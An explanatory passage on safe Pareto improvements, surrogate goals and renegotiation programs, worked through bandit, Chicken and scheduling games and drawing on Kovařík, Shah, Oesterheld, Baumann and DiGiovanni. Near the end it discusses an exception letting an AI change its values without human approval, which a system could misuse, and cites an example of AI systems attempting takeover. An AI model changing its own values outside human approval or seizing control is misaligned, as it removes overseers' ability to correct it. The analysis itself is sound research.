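Players who care more about the present, or who may not meet again, are harder to deter. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next ambush is worth compared with the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next ambush. A merchant who always gives in to unarmed bandits gets 4 each time, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. One who resists gets 9 once and 3 from then on. Giving in is at least as good if

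4/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 5/6.

The merchant gains 5 by resisting now and loses 1 in every later ambush, so it is deterred only if it expects at least five more ambushes. This threshold is a new calculation from Kovařík's payoffs, because he considers only players who don't discount future payoffs. A harsher punishment can't lower the threshold, because the merchant can always get 3 by giving in.

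The bandits must also be willing to carry out the punishment. In any single ambush they earn 1 more by using the SPI, so after a betrayal they would be tempted to leave their weapons at home again. Suppose that if they do, both sides switch permanently to the equilibrium of the one-shot game, where the caravan resists and the bandits get −1. Relenting then earns the bandits 4 once and −1 ever after, while staying armed earns them 3 each time, so they prefer to stay armed if δ is at least 1/5. No further threat is needed to keep both sides in the one-shot equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing only its own action in any single ambush.

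None of this works if the end date is known. The merchant has nothing to lose by resisting in the last ambush, so the bandits can't reward good behaviour in the one before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier ambush, so the merchant resists every time.

The effect of repetition also depends on outside options, and it protects a partner whom the merchant needs better than it protects a robber. Bandits who can farm can't punish the merchant by leaving, since the merchant would get 9 from an empty road. Rangers can, because without them the merchant stays at home and gets 0. The merchant then keeps paying unarmed rangers if 4/(1 − δ) is at least 9, which requires a discount factor of only 5/9. The rangers' threat is also easier to believe, because mutual withdrawal is already an equilibrium of a single round.

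The folk theorem also allows less equal arrangements. The merchant could insist on resisting in every fifth ambush, which would give the merchant an average of 5 and the bandits an average of 3. The bandits would then be as well off as before anyone thought of the SPI. If the merchant resisted in four out of five ambushes, the bandits would average 0, and this could also be an equilibrium if the players were patient enough. So repetition makes the peaceful robbery possible but doesn't ensure that the two sides will settle on it.

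### When a refusal is not a betrayal

Under the punishment described above, bandits treat every refusal as a betrayal, although a refusal doesn't by itself break the SPI. If a tenth of caravans always resisted, bandits who took up arms permanently after the first refusal would lose the agreement after ten ambushes on average.

A temporary punishment does less damage. If δ is 0.95, the bandits need to come armed for only four ambushes after each refusal to deter the merchant from refusing more often than the old rate of one in ten. On average, four armed ambushes would follow every ten peaceful ones, so the two sides would lose about 29 percent of the agreement's benefit to undeserved punishments.

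The bandits could instead watch how often the caravan refuses. Three or more refusals in ten ambushes would happen about 7 percent of the time if the merchant kept to the old rate, and about 32 percent of the time if the merchant doubled it. A doubled rate would therefore usually go unnoticed over ten ambushes, and it would earn the merchant an extra 0.5 per ambush at the bandits' expense. The bandits might tolerate it, because they remain better off than without the SPI as long as the caravan refuses less than 30 percent of the time.

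Punishment and reputation work best when a breach is easy to detect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies SPIs built from promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. In the token game, for example, each driver can check whether the other acted and paid as the two written words required. A promise to refuse no more often than before is harder to check, because no one can tell from a single ambush whether the merchant has kept it.

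### Who sees whose choice

Kovařík also considers bandits who can bind themselves openly before the merchant gives its orders, and merchants who can predict perfectly what the bandits will do. In both cases the bandits should refuse the SPI, because signing was the dominant choice only when the merchant couldn't respond to it. If the bandits visibly keep their weapons, the merchant tells the caravan to give in, and the bandits get 3. If they visibly sign, the merchant tells the caravan to resist, and the bandits get −1.

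In a third case, the bandits are expected to stay armed but can secretly switch to the SPI, and the merchant finds out in time with probability q. Switching gets the bandits 4 if the merchant doesn't notice and −1 if it does, or 4 − 5q on average. Kovařík says that refusing, which gets them 3, is best in this case as well, which is true as long as q is at least 1/5.

Bandits who can commit publicly have a better option than refusing outright. They can commit to a lottery that sends them out unarmed slightly less than half the time, and hide the result of each draw. The merchant must then give the same orders whether or not the bandits are armed. If a share y of ambushes is unarmed, giving in is worth 3 + y to the merchant and resisting is worth −2 + 11y, so giving in is better when y is below 1/2. Each side then gets almost 3.5, which captures about half the benefit of a fully peaceful arrangement.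 This works only if the merchant trusts the odds and the bandits keep each draw secret.

The merchant would also like to commit first. If the bandits see that the caravan has binding orders to resist and they must still make a demand, they do best to come unarmed, and the merchant gets 9. But if both sides commit before either has seen the other's choice, armed bandits meet a caravan that must resist, and each side gets −2.

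DiGiovanni describes the same danger for AI systems. Two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource before either can verify the other's commitment, leaving them with incompatible demands. A promise to back down if the demands clash might not help, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more. Visible commitments work better when each side can make its commitment conditional on the other's, as in the game between programs, where the peaceful robbery was an equilibrium.

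### A reputation for keeping the agreement

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who read Kovařík's report and proposed the toy-gun promise, objected that bandits in the population model can't tell merchants apart. If they could, they would use toy guns against a merchant known for honouring the SPI and real ones against everyone else, so he expected such a merchant to outcompete its neighbours.

Kovařík replied that every merchant would want to sign, and that bandits can't tell whether a merchant's caravans resist more often than they would have without the SPI. Shah agreed that bandits should come unarmed only if the merchant's commitment also covers how often its caravans resist.

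The bandits should leave their weapons at home only if they are fairly sure the merchant will still give in. Suppose the merchant is either faithful and always gives in, or an opportunist who gives in only to armed bandits. If r is the chance that the merchant is faithful, coming unarmed earns the bandits 4r − (1 − r) on average, and coming armed earns them 3. Coming unarmed is therefore worthwhile only if r is at least 4/5.

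This makes it difficult to start a reputation. Both kinds of merchant give in to armed bandits, so bands can't tell them apart from a record of armed robberies, however long. Some band has to risk coming unarmed. If a band thinks that half of all merchants are faithful, it loses 1.5 on average by making a first unarmed attempt, but has an even chance of finding a merchant from whom it can earn 1 more in every later ambush. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the band expects to ambush the same merchant at least three more times. A band that is only passing through would rather leave the attempt to others.

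A faithful merchant could distinguish itself from an opportunist by paying for the first attempt, but only if it paid more than 6. An opportunist gets 9 from unarmed bandits and 3 from armed ones, so it would also be willing to pay up to 6. The faithful merchant would need more than six peaceful robberies to earn back the larger payment.

Once a merchant has a good name, news shared among the bands helps to protect it. Ignoring discounting, a merchant who meets a particular band in one ambush out of ten would need to expect about fifty more ambushes for that band's anger alone to deter a betrayal. If all the bands hear of the betrayal and respond, five are enough. But a merchant who plans to retire soon may still exploit its good name by betraying a band.

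A surrogate goal raises a similar problem. In Baumann's account, people learn what an agent values mainly by watching what it does. Alice avoids danger every day, so a threatener can see that she wants to live. But ideally she spends nothing on her surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres, so nobody sees any sign that she cares about it. She could make the goal believable by wasting some money on it. Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems might avoid this expense if their designers made their goals transparent to everyone.

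The victim can also make up for the bandits' doubt with a larger discount. If a peaceful robbery earns the bandits 3 + g instead of 4, where g is the discount, and a refused robbery still costs them 1, they will come unarmed when r is at least 4/(4 + g). They would have to be about 98 percent sure that the merchant is faithful with a discount of 0.1, but only about 57 percent sure with a discount of 3. DiGiovanni's cost ratio above 1 serves the same purpose.

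### What only the threatener knows

Uncertainty about the threatener causes a different problem. Baumann's 2019 model of private information starts from a threat game in which the victim can give in, which transfers R to the threatener, or refuse. If the victim refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat or walk away. If the threat is carried out, the victim loses T and the threatener loses C. If the threatener walks away, neither loses anything. If everybody knows that C is positive, the threatener will walk away, so the victim has no reason to give in.

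The threat becomes believable when only the threatener knows θ, its payoff from carrying out the threat. Some threateners have a positive θ, perhaps because they value a fearsome reputation, and they will go through with the threat. The victim should then give in if the demand, R, is less than its loss from the threat, T, multiplied by the chance that θ is positive. If the victim would lose 20 and the demand is for 5, it gives in when it thinks that chance is more than a quarter. Otherwise it refuses, and the threateners with a positive θ carry out the threat.

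Now add a surrogate goal that the threatener fully believes in. Carrying out a threat is worth θ_O to the threatener if it targets the original goal and θ_S if it targets the surrogate goal. If threats are carried out with probability p, the surrogate goal saves the victim

p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O),

where the last term is the chance that the threatener prefers the surrogate target.

The cost comes from bargaining. Let α measure how credible the threat is, from 0 to 1. If the two sides can't agree, the victim expects to lose αT and the threatener expects to lose αC. A deal at price R therefore gains the victim αT − R and the threatener αC + R. Maximizing the product of these gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does, gives

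R = α(T − C)/2.

If the threat is fully credible and T is 20, the victim pays 5 when carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 10, and 7 when it would cost 6. Baumann concedes that other disagreement points are possible, but is mainly interested in the general pattern.

Together, these two results mean that a surrogate goal helps the victim on average if the expected harm, pT, is greater than α/2 times the threatener's average saving when they choose the surrogate target.

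Suppose carrying out the threat would lower the victim's payoff by 20, the threat is fully credible, and bargaining breaks down one time in ten, so the expected harm is 2. As in Baumann's example, each of the threatener's two payoffs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies Baumann's formulas to these new figures.

| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average | Threats deflected | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net benefit |
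|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (dearer by 1) | 24% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.52 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.84 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.97 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 2.00 | about 0 |

The victim does best when the surrogate threat costs about 1.2 less on average, even though one threat in five still targets what the victim really cares about. Deflecting nearly all threats would lead to worse deals that cancel the whole benefit.

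Baumann warns that for some values no degree of discount may make a surrogate goal worthwhile. That can't happen with normally distributed costs, because the victim can always choose a surrogate goal so unattractive that the few threateners who still prefer it save almost nothing. The benefit is then tiny but positive. The warning does apply if the savings stay large. Suppose that, however unattractive the victim makes the surrogate goal, threateners who find the surrogate threat cheaper save 5 on average. The bargaining loss per deflected threat is then 2.5 for a fully credible threat, more than the expected harm of 2.

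The model also shows why threatener-neutrality is hard to achieve. A threatener who can choose between two targets, and who knows the cost of each, is never worse off than one who has only the original target. Even the surrogate threat in the first row, which usually costs more than the original, improves the threatener's position by 0.2 on average. The victim could offset this by conceding slightly less to both kinds of threat, but bargaining would then break down more often, and threateners whose costs are no lower for the surrogate target would be worse off.

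In this model the threatener must choose a single target, but a real one might threaten both. In an earlier post, Baumann notes that if Bob wants the largest possible threat, he could threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere. It may help if Alice's dislike of spheres grows without limit as they get larger, because Bob could then increase the threat by making the sphere bigger, without also threatening to kill her.

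### Turning down a good offer

Players can also have private information about how much they mind a breakdown. Kovařík's example is a variant of Chicken in which two friends go out together, and each can play the cool guy or the wingman who makes the other look good. A cool guy with a wingman gets 3 and the wingman gets 0. Two wingmen get 1 each, and two cool guys normally get 0 each. An SPI could replace the clash between two cool guys with a lottery over which of them becomes the wingman, worth 1.5 to each if the odds are even.

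But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the second friend doesn't mind a clash much and gets 2 from it, and only the second friend knows whether this is so. A neutral device that proposes a lottery without this information can't guarantee both fairness and acceptance. A second friend who gets 2 from a clash will refuse the even lottery, so it has a 90 percent chance of being accepted. (Kovařík's report gives 50 percent, which would be right if the two types were equally common.) A lottery that favours the second friend two to one is worth 1 to the first friend and 2 to the second, and both types will accept it.

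The first friend averages 1.35 per clash under the even lottery and 1 under the uneven one, and so prefers to risk a refusal. This changes if more than a third of such friends don't mind a clash.

If the friends go out together often, the second friend may refuse the even lottery just to get better terms. Suppose the first friend makes the proposals and offers the uneven lottery after a refusal. A second friend who hates clashes then gives up 1.5 in a clash today to gain 0.5 in each later one. This is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 3/4, even though both friends would have gained from the even lottery.

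The bluff can't work if everyone tries it, because a refusal would then carry no information. The first friend should offer better terms only if at least a third of refusals come from people who really don't mind clashing. These people make up a tenth of second friends, so up to 22 percent of the others can bluff before refusals stop being convincing. At that level, the second friend refuses the first proposal 30 percent of the time, and two thirds of these refusals are bluffs.

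Binding commitments don't solve the problem of private payoffs as easily as they solve other problems. Kovařík points out that when everybody knows the payoffs, players can treat even a long game with hidden moves as a single choice between complete plans, and commit to one. But when payoffs are private, a player who hates clashes can't commit on behalf of the person they would have been if they didn't mind clashes.

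He suggests that each player could privately tell a trusted third party what it cares about. The third party would then replace bad outcomes with better ones, without announcing the replacements beforehand, since an announcement might reveal what the players had said. This would still depend on the players being honest, and a friend who hates clashes would claim not to mind them if this raised the payoff from 1.5 to 2. The third party could remove the temptation by replacing only three quarters of clashes for anyone who makes this claim. Lying would then yield 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, the same as telling the truth. By this calculation, the first friend would get 1.425 per clash on average, more than under either lottery, but a few clashes would still go ahead.

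The players could also bargain directly over which agreement to use. For this to work fully, what they learn about each other while bargaining must not affect how they then play. Kovařík thinks it might help if the representatives didn't know which agreement was in force. Keeping this from them seems simple with an override, which replaces the outcome after they act, but difficult with surrogate goals, which change what they want.

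Accepting an SPI can also send an unwelcome signal. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists "signalling aggressiveness" among three obstacles that could keep an agent from joining one. DiGiovanni adds that agents may judge each other by crude signs, such as whether they use SPIs, because they fear somebody could exploit a more detailed assessment. An agent that stays out might then bargain harder against those that join. If bandits took a merchant's signature as proof that it fears a fight, they might come armed and demand more than half the goods, and a merchant who expected this would have reason not to sign.

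## Can a player commit to bargain as if the agreement did not exist?

A merchant who wants bandits to leave their weapons at home has to make a promise about how its caravans will behave. Shah and Kovařík discussed this promise at length in the comments on Kovařík's report before noticing that they meant different promises. Shah had written about "treating" unarmed demands like armed ones, and Kovařík about "responding" to them the same way.

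### Two kinds of promise

Under Kovařík's version, the caravan responds to an unarmed demand exactly as it would to an armed one, but the merchant can still choose whether to order it to resist or give in. If a share e of the bandits still come armed, resisting earns 9 − 11e on average and giving in earns 4 − e, so resisting earns more whenever fewer than half are armed, as in the population model. If one band in ten is armed, for example, resisting earns 7.9 and giving in earns 3.9. The merchant can therefore tell every caravan to resist without breaking its promise.

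Shah's version also fixes the caravans' orders. The merchant first works out how often its caravans would resist if all demands were armed. The caravans then resist that often, whether or not the bandits they meet have weapons. In Kovařík's default equilibrium they would never resist armed bandits, so unarmed bandits get 4. Shah argued, and Kovařík agreed, that bandits should disarm only in return for this second promise, because the first leaves them worse off than staying armed would.

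Shah also compared the merchant's temptation to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Once the prediction is made, taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more, but people who reliably take one box end up richer. Shah asked whether Kovařík would object to taking one box on the grounds that people have an incentive to change their minds. Shah thought this incentive only shows that some AI designs are bad, and that anyone who wants to use SPIs should build systems that keep their promises.

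Kovařík accepted this point about design. But Newcomb's problem is easier in one respect. Someone who resolves to take one box knows exactly what to do, whereas the merchant has to know what orders it would have given without the agreement.

### What would the merchant have done?

Kovařík wrote that he understood how to make the first promise but had no clue how to make the second. If unarmed robbery had never been an option, history might have gone very differently, and it might not even be clear who "you" would be. For example, the merchant's family might have hired guards long ago or built its business on another road.

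The payoffs don't settle the question either, because the base game has equilibria with and without resistance. A merchant could claim that its caravans would have resisted, and nobody could refute this from the payoffs alone. The merchant also has a motive to say so, since resisting unarmed bandits is worth 5 more than giving in to them.

The bandits can rely more on the merchant's past behaviour. Kovařík mentions that agents could commit to keep the same policy for a certain period, and the merchant could use this to freeze its orders at their recent level. But a merchant who expects the freeze can order its caravan to resist more often beforehand. Each time the caravan resists armed bandits before the freeze, the merchant gets −2 instead of 3, a loss of 5. Each time it resists unarmed bandits afterwards, the merchant gains 5. Ignoring discounting, the merchant benefits from building a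 false record if the freeze will cover more ambushes than the record does. With a record of ten ambushes and a freeze of twenty, it would gain 50 overall. Bandits who have to make a demand would still sign, as in the meta-game.

The record should therefore come from a time when the merchant didn't expect an agreement. But an old record may not show what the merchant would do today. For example, if the bandits have since gotten better weapons, even a merchant who had never heard of SPIs might resist less often.

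Shah and Kovařík disagreed partly because they had different cases in mind. Shah was thinking of a single AI system that is far more powerful than its rivals, pursues human values and might have to deal with distant civilizations. Kovařík was thinking of many people and institutions whose AI systems meet repeatedly. He expected those with more aggressive systems to outcompete the rest, as in his population model.

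Shah also suggested that people and institutions find it hard to make credible commitments at all. Kovařík agreed, except perhaps for legal contracts. He gave the example of a head of state who threatens a suicidal war and is stubborn enough to start it. Others in the government might stage a coup first, so the leader's commitment doesn't bind the state.

Kovařík thought the second promise was more realistic for a single dominant AI system. But such a system might invent SPIs by itself, which would make human research on them less useful now. Oesterheld had some sympathy for this argument but still thought the research worthwhile, because SPIs might depend on subtle features of an agent's design that its designers would otherwise overlook.

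### Sending a lawyer

Another approach is to leave the players few opportunities to change their policies. Oesterheld's cases of immediate self-modification and isolated interactions both do this.

In his most detailed example, two people each send a lawyer to play a game for them. The clients sign a contract to pay their lawyers in proportion to the payoffs of the substitute game (the game that the SPI puts in place of the original) and to pay them nothing else. The lawyers may know that a clash in the substitute game wouldn't really hurt their clients, but it would reduce their own pay, so they have a reason to avoid it. Even if a client begged a lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would do better to ignore the request.

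The merchant could hire a caravan leader on the same terms. Suppose the leader earns a fixed wage plus a tenth of the payoffs in the substitute game, where giving in counts as 3 and resisting as −2 even if the bandits are unarmed. Resisting would then cut the leader's pay by 0.5. The merchant would gain 5 and save that 0.5, so the merchant would be willing to offer a secret bonus of up to 5.5 for resisting. Giving the leader a larger share wouldn't remove the temptation, because the two of them together would still be 5 better off if the caravan resisted. So the ban on other payments is essential, and it would have to cover favours such as a promise of future work.

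The clients also choose whom to hire. Oesterheld acknowledged that a client who knows how aggressively different lawyers negotiate might pick a tougher one because of the SPI. But he said people might just use their usual lawyer, and he doubted that they could easily tell how tough a lawyer is. Kovařík suspected that people are better at judging this than they realize.

Suppose the merchant chooses between two caravan leaders, one who resists 10 percent of the time and one who resists 50 percent of the time. Without the SPI the merchant wants the milder leader, and with it the tougher one. If the merchant can't tell them apart, caravans resist 30 percent of the time with or without the SPI. If the merchant can always tell them apart, the SPI raises resistance from 10 to 50 percent. The bandits gain from the SPI only if resistance rises by less than 20 percentage points, which happens when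 the merchant identifies the right leader less than 75 percent of the time.

Kovařík also wondered whether clients already select lawyers for toughness, because sending lawyers to argue may itself be something like an SPI. He expected such selection to be weakest for one-off events. That is reassuring for an isolated interaction like Oesterheld's, but less so for institutions that negotiate every week.

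### Participation and foreknowledge

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda tries to say more precisely what bargaining as before would mean. Counterparts won't join an SPI if joining invites higher demands, and DiGiovanni offers two possible conditions to rule this out:

- **Participation independence:** an agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
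- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent demands the same as it would have if it had known, before setting its demands, that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that the counterpart would not take part.

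Suppose the counterpart always demands 50 percent. Suppose also that an ordinary conflict leaves both sides with nothing, while the SPI's milder conflict leaves each with the equivalent of 30 percent.

| What the counterpart does | What the agent demands | What the counterpart gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part | 60% | 30% |
| Refuses, and the agent didn't know it would | 60% | 0% |
| Refuses, and the agent knew it would | 50% | 50% |

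Once the agent has set its demand, the counterpart does better by taking part in the SPI. But the counterpart would have done better still if the agent had never counted on one.

Kovařík's meta-game has the same structure. The merchant gives its orders without seeing whether the bandits will sign, so its orders don't depend on their choice and it satisfies participation independence, even though it tells the caravan to resist. But if it had known the bandits would stay armed, it would have told the caravan to give in. The bandits get −1 if they sign, −2 if they refuse and the merchant didn't expect it, and 3 if they refuse and the merchant knew in advance. Participation independence gives the bandits a reason to sign, but only foreknowledge independence would preserve the 3 they used to get.

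DiGiovanni also gives formal definitions. Let p be the programs that the agents would use without the SPI, and let f be the SPI, which turns each agent's program pᵢ into a new program f(p)ᵢ. Let d stand for the demands that a program makes. Both conditions require the SPI to preserve demands:

d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ).

Participation independence also requires pᵢ to be the program that agent i would have chosen if the others had used their original programs. Foreknowledge independence requires pᵢ to be the program that agent i would have chosen if it had *believed* that the others would use their original programs. DiGiovanni treats these as working definitions and may revise them.

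In Kovařík's version of the merchant's promise, the caravan responds to armed and unarmed bandits alike, but the merchant can choose any orders, so the promise only preserves demands. Shah's version is close to foreknowledge independence but departs further from reality, because Shah asks what the merchant would do if nobody could make unarmed demands, whereas foreknowledge independence changes only what the merchant believes about these particular bandits. That change is easier to imagine for a single ambush, but a merchant that had held the belief for twenty years might have built a very different business.

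### Which condition is harder to meet?

Participation independence can hold almost automatically. In the model by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, the agents choose their programs independently. Their renegotiation programs also make the same demands whether or not the other side uses one, and a counterpart that can read the program can check this. In this model, participation independence and some further assumptions about what the agents believe are enough for each agent to prefer taking part.

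Foreknowledge independence is harder to check because it depends on why an agent chose its program. A program that demands 60 percent looks the same whether its designer always wanted 60 percent or raised the demand from 50 because an SPI was available. The two conditions coincide if the agent sets its demands after learning whether its counterpart will take part.

Researchers haven't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for it is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it limits the damage when other agents refuse to use SPIs. In the table above, the agent's higher demand turns an even split into a conflict that leaves both sides with nothing. An agent that satisfied foreknowledge independence would have demanded 50 percent and reached a deal.

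The condition also removes a reason to refuse in public. Without it, the counterpart in the table gets 50 percent instead of 30 if it can announce its refusal before the agent sets its demand. Kovařík's bandits can benefit in the same way by openly keeping their weapons. But the counterpart gains nothing from the announcement if the agent would have demanded 50 percent anyway.

### Why the surrogate goal should come first

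A player could try to meet this condition by changing what it wants before it decides how to bargain. DiGiovanni argues that an agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, and so doesn't want to provoke them by demanding too much. An agent that sets its demands before adopting the goal doesn't yet have this reason to limit them.

Suppose the merchant plans to adopt a goal that makes it dislike a clash with unarmed bandits as much as a real fight. It would then value the clash at −2 instead of 9. If it adopts the goal before giving orders, it prefers giving in, which is worth 4. If it gives binding orders first, it still values the clash at 9 and tells the caravan to resist. It can't change these orders after adopting the goal, even if it regrets them. The bandits therefore have to know both whether and when the merchant adopted the goal.

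The merchant must also adopt the goal. If only the caravan leader has it, the merchant has no reason to worry about unarmed clashes and can hire a tougher leader.

DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld as saying that agents should adopt surrogate goals before deciding whether to make other commitments. Baumann recommended the same order in 2017 for a different reason. An agent that commits never to give in might provoke threateners to punish it. If it already has a surrogate goal, they will target that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. The agent would still want to avoid this, so its surrogate goal should make it cautious about such commitments.

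The stake also has to last. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to use the same trick again. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she might protect herself by adopting a second surrogate goal or removing the first. If she expects to do either, she can already bargain as if threats against the spheres won't matter to her. Baumann replies that she could fix her new values, for instance by making it a goal in itself to keep them, but concedes that it isn't clear how to do this and that a complete ban on changing her values could prevent changes she has good reasons to make.

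A surrogate goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat has a similar problem. Baumann likes this design because it doesn't interfere with Alice's ordinary life. In one version, Alice doesn't mind most spheres but already dislikes any made to carry out a threat, so she has a reason to consider such threats when she plans ahead. In another, she doesn't care about spheres at all until a threat changes her values, so she could commit to a tough policy before the first threat arrives. Baumann presents these as two descriptions of the same idea, but they give Alice different incentives when she sets her demands.

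Alice should also tell others about the change before she makes it. Baumann points out that afterwards she has a strong incentive to keep the goal secret, because anyone who knows about it can use it to threaten her.

### What this asks of AI developers

Long before an AI system adopts a surrogate goal, its developers may make many decisions that affect bargaining, such as choosing its training data, rewarding it for good deals and deciding which version to release. If they expect the surrogate goal to make conflict less damaging, they may come to favour tougher systems, just as the merchant came to favour tougher caravan leaders. Oesterheld worries that he would fail foreknowledge independence in this way, by changing how he trains his AI system over twenty years.

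For a single model and a single threat, we can find out in practice how the model would have behaved. Oesterheld and colleagues use the original model's response to an ordinary threat as the standard for its response to a surrogate threat. In their translation method, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and responds in a fresh context. If detection and translation work perfectly, the response must follow the same pattern as the response to an ordinary threat.

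Doing all three steps in one long chain of reasoning wouldn't give this guarantee. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect, for example, that an explanation of surrogate goals could make the model answer more like a text on game theory, because language models tend to continue in the style of what they have read.

They also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. They collected the original model's responses to ordinary threats, then trained the model to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. In their tests, fine-tuning and the three-step method both matched the original behaviour much better than simply instructing the model to adopt a surrogate goal.

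Both methods take the original model as given. If developers had trained it to refuse half of all threats because they were counting on a surrogate goal, the methods would reproduce that policy. Developers could guard against this by keeping a model from before they planned to use a surrogate goal and comparing the new one with it. They would have far more data than bandits who see only a few ambushes. With 1,000 simulated threats, they could measure a refusal rate of 10 percent to within about 2 percentage points. But outsiders would need to know that the developers had deployed the model they tested. The older model might also be a poor guide to how a more capable one should bargain.

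The alternative is to postpone decisions about bargaining until the system has its surrogate goal. DiGiovanni leaves open which decisions developers would need to postpone. Based on the argument about order, these should probably include how much to demand, which threats to resist and whether to make binding commitments. Developers can't postpone everything, though, because a system trained to negotiate prices or settle disputes will pick up some bargaining habits before it has a surrogate goal.

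Full delegation might also make the promise easier to verify. DiGiovanni asks whether a developer could give an AI system a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to it, so that counterparts would only have to verify the goal, and not how the system would have behaved if they had refused to take part. But the system's goals would have to be transparent in the way Baumann proposes.

Some safety rules could prevent a system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, and expects this to add very little risk. Keeping the risk low depends on the system correctly recognizing that the new goal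 is a surrogate goal and that it cannot consult humans, because a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could misuse the exception.

Waiting has risks too. DiGiovanni notes that it may be harder to persuade others to use an SPI if one side has already made its commitments. Developers who put off all bargaining commitments might find that a rival has committed first. They could reduce this risk by adopting the surrogate goal early and leaving the other commitments until later, but they would have to choose the goal before they knew much about the threats it was meant to deflect.

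## When would each player take part for its own sake?

By definition, an SPI leaves everybody at least as well off if they all use it. But each player must decide whether to use it without knowing what the others will do, and DiGiovanni lists three worries that could deter a player. Other players who take part might bargain harder because the SPI makes conflict less damaging. Players who stay out might bargain harder against anyone who joins. And players who all want an SPI might insist on different ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which none of these worries should stop a player from taking part.

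### Programs that read each other

In a program game, the players simultaneously submit programs, each of which takes the other player's program as input and returns an action in the base game. A program is a conditional commitment because it fixes in advance how its author will respond to anything the other player might submit. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 2. Countries could similarly pass climate bills that bind them only if other countries pass suitable bills.

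Players can clash even if their programs read each other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show this with a Scheduling Game, in which two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The people meet only if the assistants pick the same slot.

| Result | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

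Suppose Player 1 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Player 2 has submitted a flexible program, which asks for slot 2 but gives way to a program that always picks slot 1, and a 40 percent chance that Player 2 has submitted a program that always picks slot 2. Always picking slot 1 is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to Player 1, while giving way is worth 1, so Player 1 insists on slot 1. If Player 2 has the corresponding belief about Player 1, it insists on slot 2, and they never meet.

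Each player has made the best choice given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium.

### Renegotiating after a clash

A renegotiation program contains a default program, which its author might have submitted anyway, and a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. It works in four steps:

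1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies both players' rules to that outcome. If the rules give the same replacement, it plays its part in the replacement.
4. If the rules disagree, it does what its default would have done.

In the Scheduling Game, both players could use a rule that turns every clash into a meeting in slot 3. They would then get 1 each instead of 0.

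The replacement doesn't have to settle the dispute. In an example by DiGiovanni, two AI systems negotiate over how much influence each will have on a successor's values. One demands half, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same incompatible demands, but each then tries to take over without any doomsday device.

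A player can't lose by adding renegotiation to its default, as long as counterparts don't react badly to the renegotiation program itself. If the counterpart doesn't renegotiate, the player acts as it would have anyway. If the counterpart uses a different renegotiation rule, both sides fall back on their defaults. If the rules match, the player gets an outcome at least as good as the default one. This holds however likely the player thinks each case is.

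DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove this for any program game, assuming also that players renegotiate when they would otherwise be indifferent. In the example above, if unyielding counterparts also use the slot 3 rule, adding renegotiation raises the value of insisting from 1.8 to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2.

### Counterparts that take part

A player might still fear that its willingness to renegotiate will lead the other side to demand more. In a program game, it can check that this won't happen, because a renegotiation program makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart renegotiates (participation independence). Once Player 1 has chosen such a program, Player 2 therefore can't improve its bargaining position by refusing to renegotiate.

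But Player 1 may have chosen a tougher default because it expected to renegotiate. Suppose it thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that Player 2 will give way. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 1 is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to Player 1, so it gives way for a payoff of 1. If Player 2 insists on slot 2, Player 2 gets 3. With renegotiation, a clash leads to slot 3, so insisting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 to Player 1, and it no longer gives way. If Player 2 still insists, both players get 1. That is the same payoff for Player 1 as without renegotiation, but 2 less for Player 2.

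The next table extends this calculation to other fallbacks.

| What each player gets after a clash | Player 1 insists if it thinks the chance that Player 2 will give way is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (no renegotiation) | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 1 | 0% |

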